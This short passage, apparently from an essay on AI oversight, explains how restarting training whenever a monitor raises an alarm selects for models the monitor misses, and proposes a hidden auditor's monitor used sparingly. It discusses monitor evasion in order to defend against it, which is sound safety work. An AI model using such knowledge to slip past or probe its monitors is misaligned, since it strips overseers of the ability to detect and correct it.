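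Keeping a monitor's signal out of the reward doesn't fully protect it. A developer who restarts training whenever the monitor raises an alarm, and releases the first model that doesn't trigger it, is selecting for models that the monitor misses. This pressure is much weaker than gradient descent, because each restart supplies only one bit of information, but it grows with the number of attempts. An outside auditor could keep a separate monitor hidden from the training team. She would have to use it sparingly, since the team would learn a little about what it detects from every result she reported.
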